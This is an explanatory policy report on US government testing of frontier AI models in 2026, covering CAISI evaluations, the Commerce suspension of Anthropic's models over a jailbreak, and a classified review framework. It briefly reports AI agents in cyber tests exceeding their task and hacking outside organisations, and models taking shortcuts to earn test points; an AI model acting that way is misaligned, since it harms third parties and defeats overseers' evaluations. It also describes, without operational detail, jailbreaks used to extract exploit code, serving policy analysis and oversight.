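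Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their cyber tests, so they based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone and gave the score a wider margin of error. UK AISI has separately tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own tasks and simulated networks, so outsiders can compare its results with CAISI's. CAISI most recently tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August.

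### What system cards disclose

Developers usually publish a system card with each major model. This long document describes what the model can do and how the company tested it, and it is where the public is most likely to learn that the government examined an American model before release.

OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections on cyber evaluations by CAISI and UK AISI. The CAISI section, which starts on page 33, is less than a page long. That leaves little room to explain how long the testers had the model, which version they tested, or what OpenAI changed as a result.

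More is known about the British test of the same model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked. A card that reported only the jailbreak and the update would have made the outcome look much better.

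OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 also includes British evaluations of alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) and monitorability (how easily people can detect misbehaviour by watching the model work). British testers may be covering risks that CAISI's agreements leave out.

Anthropic's cards mostly present the company's own tests. Its June card describes two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and goes only to a small group of trusted partners.

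Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest results, partly because those results depended on Anthropic's internal testing tools. (The "CAISS" in the title is not the American government office.) A government test could help even if its questions stayed secret, because someone other than the seller would have run it.

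Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements only in May 2026, and NIST's list of the testing office's publications includes no report on any of their models.

### How much of the work is public

By 5 May, when NIST put the number of evaluations at more than 40, CAISI and its predecessor had published reports on five subjects: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, the three DeepSeek models of 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. That would be about one evaluation in eight. The share may be lower, because NIST's announcement counted 40 "such evaluations" just after describing tests under the agreements with developers. If the figure excludes Chinese models, which CAISI tests without an agreement, it covers only two of the full reports, or about one evaluation in twenty.

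Both fractions are rough because NIST has not defined what counts as an evaluation. CAISI's tests of one model for cyber, biological and chemical risks might count as one evaluation or as three. Forty evaluations since August 2024 is about two a month. That is a lot for an office with $10 million a year if each one was a full examination, so some were probably short tests of a single safeguard.

The gap seems to have widened since. On 9 June, a week after the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted that the Journal relied on unnamed sources. But NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and the Kimi K3 report followed six days later, so the pause had either ended by then or never applied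 to Chinese models. The second explanation is more likely, because every model report since June has been about a Chinese model.

### What a test can and cannot show

Testers usually treat a capability score as a lower bound on what a model can do. Breaking into a simulated network shows that a model can break into at least that network, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't, because another tester might have used better instructions, better tools or more computing time. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics without Z.ai's recommended instructions, the scores were 5 to 10% lower. CAISI also tends to get lower scores than other testers on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, probably because of differences in instructions, tools and budgets.

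CAISI described its jailbreak results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them. Anyone who downloads such a model can alter it so that it no longer refuses anything, however well the original resisted jailbreaks.

Capability scores can also be too high, because a model may have seen the answers during training or found a shortcut that earns the points without the skill. CAISSI's home page lists an article from its research blog about cheating in tests of AI agents. Private tests such as PortBench make it less likely that a model has seen the answers, but they don't necessarily reduce the use of shortcuts.

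The small sample also leaves a lot of uncertainty. Kimi K3 got full control in none of 41 attempts, but even if those 41 flaws were a fair sample of all similar flaws, its true success rate could be as high as 7%. Even a low rate is not reassuring, because an attacker with a downloaded copy can run the model thousands of times and needs only one success.

More realistic tests would help, but they carry their own risks. In August 2026 the British institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and added tighter internet controls and live monitoring. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most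 testing could resume. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, also points to disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outside organisations during testing. Cutting off internet access prevents such accidents, but testers may then underestimate what the model could do online.

The tests are still good at finding particular flaws that a developer can fix, as with ChatGPT Agent, and at comparing models under the same conditions. They can also show that models have gained a capability, so that defenders know to prepare. But no CAISI test of this kind would justify advertising a model as safe.

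### Whether the results are too secret to judge

CAISI's reports on Chinese models show how Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did on the same exploit test, with margins of error and a description of the set-up. Critics who call the government's results too secret to judge are partly right, but they are mostly wrong about cyber capability, at least for the models in these reports. The reports also compare some American safeguards with Chinese ones.

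The critics have a much better case about the tests before release. Outsiders don't know which American models CAISI has tested since 2024, except those their developers chose to mention, and can't tell how many serious flaws remained when a model went on sale. CAISI has published almost nothing about how much American models can help with biological and chemical weapons, as opposed to how often they refuse.

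Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer has fixed it, and a detailed list of what a model gets wrong about making a nerve agent could help someone correct the mistakes. Publishing the questions would also spoil the test for later models. Developers might give CAISI less access if they expected it to publish every weakness it found.

These arguments justify withholding methods and test questions, but not everything. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 reports how often the model answered dangerous biology questions and gives the results of tailored hijacking attacks, but it doesn't publish the questions or the attacks. CAISI could report on American models in the same way. Developers would object to bad publicity, and the government might not want to embarrass American companies in front of Chinese competitors, but those aren't security reasons.

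Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made a moderate case for openness in a letter to the White House on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He accepted that NSA's expertise is needed and that foreign states might steal the technology, but asked that CAISI be allowed to publish its research "to the extent possible" so that other researchers can build on it. He particularly praised CAISI's public work on Chinese models, which is the part that has continued.

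Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, goes further and wants powerful systems checked regularly against public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. Public benchmarks would let anyone repeat a test, but they become less useful as scores approach the maximum, as has happened in mathematics, and developers can train for them. A mix of public and private tests would work better, because the private ones could catch models trained to pass the public ones. CAISI has already taken a step in this direction. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October the company Scale AI published DualChem, the first public benchmark from its partnership with the office, to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry.

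Coordinated vulnerability disclosure already offers a way to handle the most sensitive findings. After giving the developer time to fix the flaw, CAISI could publish a short notice with the model's version, the test dates, the general type of weakness and whether testers had confirmed the fix. For GPT-5.5, such a notice would have shown customers that testers had not yet confirmed the fix.

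## The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected Project Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic switched both models off for all users, and access returned in stages between 26 June and 1 July. The department acted under a 2018 export-control law. CAISI has no power to delay a release, and the model-testing section of the 2 June order cannot, under the order's own terms, be read as authority for licensing.

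### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak of Fable 5 in its first days and reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed from interviews with people on several sides. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

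Accounts of that Friday differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that it never refused to fix anything. Both sides may be partly right, since Anthropic considered the finding minor and kept the models running until it received a formal order.

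That order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m. It applied to everyone abroad and to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to cut off all customers to be sure of complying. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this was because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company's other models stayed available.

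Commerce may have intended the worldwide shutdown, rather than causing it by accident with a hastily written letter. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night to point out that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, Commerce used a rule about foreigners to end Americans' access too.

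### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for exports that did not need one before. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick warned Anthropic of criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign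 person worldwide.

Both grounds also require an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users never receive the model. They send prompts to a server and get answers back. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

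Commerce could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the deemed-export rule exempts the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can, with great effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

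Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sees more merit in the government's position. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might count as technology. This would support a control on dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers, which was the factual point the two sides disputed.

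The department's procedure is also open to question. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 law sets for emerging technologies (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, testified in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not require one (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about the letters, but that doesn't obviously settle what the law requires for an interim control on an emerging technology.

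### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a copy of his letter described in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that he gave no specifics, and it understood the real issue to be the jailbreak.

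Amazon's researchers had worded their requests so that Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models and reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including the older and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

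Katie Moussouris, the disclosure specialist who later criticised Gold Eagle, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was out of proportion to it. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

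Officials described a much more serious problem. Sacks wrote that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable, and administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Officials published no test to support these claims. Anthropic's comparison is the most specific evidence available, but it comes from the company with the most to lose. It shows that the results in Amazon's report were ordinary, but it is weaker evidence of what the same technique could have produced against a harder target. No outside group appears to have published a test of that.

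### What government testers had done before the release

Federal evaluators had tested at least Fable 5. Anthropic stated on 12 June that it, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The statement does not name the American agency, give its share of the hours or mention tests of Mythos 5.

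Whether the government approved the release is less certain. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters, in a story carried by Dawn, that the government had approved it. Axios' source said only that officials knew about the launch and did not object. Several people told Fox Business that the government had described the release to Anthropic as the first test case for the June order, though the framework under that order wasn't due until August.

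Nothing on record suggests that the pre-release tests prompted the suspension. Anthropic and the main news accounts attribute it to Amazon's report. Kessler disagreed under questioning in Congress, saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. If it ran them before Lutnick's letter, it had about a day to do so.

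Officials also had an older grievance about who was given access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had shown the government a list of 111 organisations due to receive the model, got approval, and later disclosed about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the *Post*, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. This would help explain, as the jailbreak doesn't, why Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence and why he included Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

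### The terms on which access returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. The company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and NSA found its changes inadequate and asked for more, according to the official who spoke to Axios. CAISI therefore had a large say in when the release resumed, even though it cannot block a release.

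On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could approve its users one by one. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

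The technical fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic said could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the fix did little to keep attackers from finding them.

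Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This seems hard to reconcile with the report that CAISI rejected the first changes, although strong safeguards can still have a single flaw that needs fixing. CAISI has not published its assessment.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists Anthropic's three commitments in Lutnick's final letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and provides no right to a hearing or appeal.

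Anthropic's public list of commitments is longer. It offered government evaluators computing power for their research, staff to work alongside them, and expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised to take part in the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle.

### The supply-chain designation and the government's other powers

The administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic since the winter. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If he refused, Hegseth would label the company a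 supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its models without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

Anthropic refused. Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth made the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, however, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was considering asking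 the full court to review that decision.

| Government power | Use against Anthropic in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence requirement | Commerce imposed it on 12 June | Withdrawn on 30 June, with a right to reimpose |
| Supply-chain designation | Hegseth used two separate laws | Lin struck down one, and the appeals court upheld the other |
| Ban on federal use | Trump ordered it on 27 February | Lin blocked it |
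| Ban on contractors' business with Anthropic | Hegseth ordered it on 27 February | Lin blocked it |
| Defense Production Act | Hegseth threatened to use it | No order followed |
| Choice of supplier | The Pentagon can buy from Anthropic's rivals | Lin accepted this as lawful |

Choosing another supplier is the least controversial of these powers and also the weakest. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, but the company estimates that the designation cost it billions because it also drove away other customers.

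The earlier conflict probably made officials less willing to trust Anthropic's assurances, but nobody has produced evidence that it was the deciding factor in the June suspension. Hegseth linked the two by celebrating the suspension as proof that he had been right about Anthropic, but Sacks denied any connection. Lin's ruling concerned different decisions, so it doesn't show that Commerce was retaliating. Bessent, who received Jassy's warning, had also been one of the officials trying to repair relations with the company.

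### Hidden compulsion, exceptional measure or overreach

Some observers concluded that the government's voluntary system is backed by compulsion. Spencer Fane's lawyers call the June framework "coercive in practice". Kessler came close to confirming this when he told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's pathway. An administration official had already told Axios that any model at or above Mythos' level would need to go through the administration. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, though no public order required this.

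This explains companies' behavior after 12 June better than it explains the suspension. If officials had planned to make review compulsory, they could have objected when Anthropic told them about the launch. BIS sends letters like Anthropic's privately, so it is unknown whether any other developer has received one.

The government's defenders see the suspension as an exceptional use of existing law. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes a cautious regulator that stops a possible export first and settles the technical questions later. This reading fits the speed of the letter and its withdrawal after 18 days, once Anthropic had made changes. It also offers an answer to the objection that other models had the same flaw. Mythos Preview had clearly outscored GPT-5.5 in CAISI's tests of exploit writing, so a small gap in the safeguards of a Mythos-class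 model could matter more. However, no published evidence shows that this particular gap led to those stronger abilities.

The argument that the order was overreach rests on its breadth. Concern about Chinese and Russian military intelligence does not explain why Canadian and American civilians had to lose access. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in statute. It warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

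Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down, arguing among other things that it exceeded Commerce's authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, leaving little for a court to strike down, and no court appears to have ruled on their legality.

The legal objections are strong, but they would not have helped Anthropic on the night of 12 June. A company that faces criminal penalties for defying an order has to comply first and sue later, even if a court would eventually overturn it. In that sense the government has compulsory power over model releases, whether or not Congress meant to grant it.

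Judging whether officials had good grounds to use that power requires documents that remain private, namely Amazon's report and any government test results from before 5:21 p.m. that Friday. The four House members asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision, the standard he had applied to other models, and the date anyone first warned Anthropic. They wanted answers by 26 June, but Commerce does not appear to have published any.

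## The classified framework for covered frontier models

Section 3 of the June order required officials to create a review procedure, and they still had seven weeks to finish it when the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models on 12 June. On 3 August a White House official announced that they had met the deadline but would not describe the procedure, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The procedure is a voluntary framework under which developers can show the government their most capable models before release. Outsiders know its contents only from the order and from people who attended briefings and spoke to journalists anonymously.

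The order classifies the benchmark (the set of tests) and the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model, but not the framework itself. The official told Axios that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it.

### Who saw it, and the meeting of 4 August

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sent joint feedback on a draft before the deadline, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. They asked to keep running A/B tests during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. (In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results.) Some in the industry had earlier pushed to cut the review period from the 90 days in the May draft to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence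 Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The signed order set it at 30 days.

On Tuesday 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with a larger group. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies as attendees, and other reports add Google. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Both accounts may be right, since Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* refers to several meetings that day.

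Officials told the companies that the government would not publish the framework. They also promised a public event later in August to promote it, as Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported. The timing made the secrecy harder to defend. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers, as Rozen (2026) noted in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. OpenAI reported two more breaches within hours of the meeting.

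It isn't clear how finished the framework was. Forlini's sources said the companies were reviewing a current draft, and Campus Technology reported that the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations. Officials may have completed a text by 1 August and left some practical arrangements for later.

### Which developers have joined or used it

Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. But the White House announced no agreement, and Campus Technology noted that no participant had publicly described one. Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that by mid-October the administration had said it had a testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. The largest developers have therefore probably accepted the framework in principle, but it is unclear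 which models, if any, have gone through it.

The government was already reviewing models before the framework existed. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and the two worked closely together ahead of the public launch thirteen days later, on 9 July. On 21 July Google said it had given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber. Forlini suggests the framework would formalise such arrangements, which seems right, but neither case shows how the finished rules work.

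Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism of the framework from Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of government power. A coalition from the left and the right also called for publication, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News checked on 10 September and when Johnson checked in mid-October.

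### One model's route to release

The table uses invented dates for a hypothetical developer that has built a closed model, which customers can use but can't download. The developer wants to release it to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. "Order" means the official text provides for the step, "reported" means journalists' sources described it, and "inferred" means it is a guess based on the rest.

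| Date | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The developer asks whether its model is covered | Order |
| 12–28 January | The government runs the classified benchmark | Order for the benchmark, inferred for how testers get the model |
| 29 January | NSA's director decides that the model is covered | Order |
| 30 January – 1 March | Agencies review the model | Order for the time limit, reported for the security conditions |
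| February | The developer and the government choose trusted partners | Order for the joint choice, inferred for the timing |
| 1 March | Partners receive the model | Order |
| 1 April | The public receives the model | Inferred, since the order sets no interval |

The developer could have come forward much earlier, because the order covers models still under development. But Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that officials at the August meeting encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. A late submission is more likely to match the released version, but the developer also learns late whether the framework applies, and may already have promised customers a release date.

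Almost nothing about the benchmark is public. The official who spoke to Reuters gave no details about the metrics or how the government will report results. The tests may resemble CAISI's published ones, perhaps with secret targets such as copies of government systems. The law firm Ropes & Gray states in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that NSA administers the benchmarks, though the order made the Treasury, NSA and CISA jointly responsible for developing them.

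The order gives the government up to 30 days with a *covered* model, but testers can't establish that a model is covered without access to it. The developer must either provide access earlier, on unpublished terms, or supply scores from tests that it or CAISI has already run. If the early access doesn't count towards the 30 days, the process could take considerably longer than a month, as it does in the table.

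Press accounts disagree on what the 30 days mean. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that companies would be expected to provide access at least 30 days before public release, whereas the order allows access for *up to* 30 days before trusted partners receive the model. The reporter may have misread the order, but if the framework changed the rule, outsiders would have no way to tell.

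Under the order, the NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, using a threshold of cyber capability. Axios' sources described a looser definition that covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk. They said the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A fixed threshold would cover more companies as ordinary models improve, while a state-of-the-art requirement would only ever cover the leaders, even after their competitors' models could hack a hospital. "National security risk" could also include help with biological weapons, which the order's benchmark doesn't measure.

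Agencies share the threshold with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model is covered without learning how far it exceeds the threshold. No appeal procedure is public. According to Campus Technology, five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, asked the administration on 3 August what appeal or remedy a developer would have.

During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from more than one office would take part. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", without specifying whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's staff. If she is right, the framework affects how companies use their models internally before release, which CAISI's agreements don't clearly do. But the order requires protection against insider risk,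 so the limit may be meant for government employees who could leak or copy a model. A broad ban on the developer's staff is also hard to reconcile with the promise not to interfere with A/B testing. A limit on government staff, or a partial limit on both groups, seems more likely.

The framework gives the government no power to block the release, even if reviewers are alarmed. They could ask the developer to strengthen the safeguards or wait, but the developer could refuse, knowing that Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic in June over a single jailbreak.

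The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. One aim of early access is to "strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", according to the order's text as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. A power company and the maker of a widely used operating system would be natural candidates. It is unclear whether a foreign government could qualify, although Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American models for two years. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not reply.

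### Whether CAISI tests the same model again

According to other accounts, the companies at the August meeting included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. These four also have testing agreements with CAISI. The framework and the agreements overlap most in cybersecurity.

| | CAISI's agreements | The August framework |
|---|---|---|
| Main subjects | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Cyber capability, possibly other security risks |
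| When | Before and after release | Before trusted partners receive the model |
| Who decides what the result means | The developer, with CAISI's advice | NSA's director decides whether the model is covered |
| Known participants | Five developers | No official list |

It is unclear from public information whether a developer goes through two sets of cyber tests. Officials were arguing as early as June over who should review models, according to Gizmodo. The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role through NIST, which suggests that NSA's work is separate. But in October, Johnson still described CAISI as the administration's main body for evaluating and testing models.

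It would make sense for CAISI's staff to do much of the testing and for NSA to add the classified parts. They may well work this way already, since NSA takes part in CAISI's testing task force and both offices examined Anthropic's proposed fix in June. If they don't, the developer in the example would have to support two teams asking similar questions in the same few weeks, and the teams might not see each other's results.

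Some duplication would be useful because two teams with different methods can catch each other's mistakes, and a developer would find it harder to train a model to pass both sets of tests. But if NSA repeated CAISI's cyber tests while nobody had time to test for biological risks, CAISI's $10 million a year would be poorly spent.

A company can also join one arrangement without the other. Meta and Nvidia attended the August meeting but have announced no agreement with CAISI. If Meta submitted a closed model under the framework, NSA could assess the model's hacking ability without any federal office testing whether it could help someone make a nerve agent.

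### What the secrecy protects

Campus Technology argues for keeping the benchmark secret because detailed tests of offensive hacking could show attackers how to evaluate or improve their own systems. Secrecy also stops developers from training for the questions, as it does with CAISI's private tests. Under this framework, a developer that knew the questions might even train its model to fail them to avoid a review.

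Keeping the threshold secret also makes it harder to game. If a company knew that a model became covered at 60% on some test, it could aim for 58% and release the model without a review. A foreign intelligence service could also learn from a public threshold which attacks NSA considers dangerous, and perhaps which ones it thinks American networks can withstand.

A Semafor columnist offers a different defence, comparing AI to aircraft in the 1920s and arguing that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government has little to hide. He thinks the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. He is probably right about why NSA values early access. But this strengthens the case for outside oversight, because a developer that submits a model for a safety review may not want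 to supply a spy agency with a hacking tool. The order requires rules on how the government may use a submitted model, but the White House has kept those rules private.

These are all reasons to hide the tests, the threshold and perhaps the results. They don't explain why the public can't read the rules on confidentiality, the procedure for disputes or the criteria for choosing partners, which would tell an attacker little. The five senators gave the administration 30 days to send an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, which would separate the two kinds of information.

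### The lack of an outside check

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public can't judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks, or see which organisations shaped the framework.

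The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned that NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can notice a badly designed test. The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These are nonprofit organisations that do long-term work for the government, such as MITRE, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and CERT/CC's parent institute. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

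This proposal is practical because it answers the objection that outsiders can't be trusted with secret tests. However, the centres would be less independent of the government than of the companies. They have contracts with the department that contains NSA, and a centre might hesitate to tell a major customer that its benchmark is poor. The federation admits that an extra assessor would take time and money. Checking the benchmark once or twice a year, instead of checking every decision, would avoid most of the delay in a 30-day review.

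OpenAI has a more ordinary reason to want clear rules. Before the August meeting, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for a national framework with "defined criteria, timelines" and a process for quick deployment. If the accounts of the framework's vague definitions are accurate, OpenAI got a timeline but few defined criteria. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than Biden's approach. Section 3 doesn't authorise compulsory licences, but a developer that can't see the rules has little basis for objecting when an official asks for more than they require.

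### Who becomes a trusted partner

Early access to a covered model has commercial as well as defensive value. A security company that gets the model a month before its competitors can find more flaws, win customers and prepare products. A bank can fix its systems while other banks wait. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, so a company left out can't tell whether it failed a requirement or just lacked the right contacts.

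The federation wants NIST to consult NSA and CISA and publish criteria based on an organisation's function. These might favour, for example, organisations that maintain software used in hospitals or run part of the power grid. Attackers would learn very little from public criteria, since they already know that power companies are important. The criteria would also help developers. In June officials and Anthropic had a dispute, partly over a list of organisations due to receive Mythos, and a written standard might have made it clear earlier which ones would be contentious.

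A list of the chosen partners is more sensitive, because an attacker trying to steal an unreleased model would start with the partner that had the weakest security. The government could reasonably withhold the names until the model is released publicly.

### Smaller developers and open-weight models

People in the industry told Semafor that companies that officials didn't brief may never volunteer for a review because they don't know what it involves. Reviews are also harder for small companies to afford. Anthropic and OpenAI already have security teams and people in Washington who know whom to call, while a start-up with forty employees might have to hire some.

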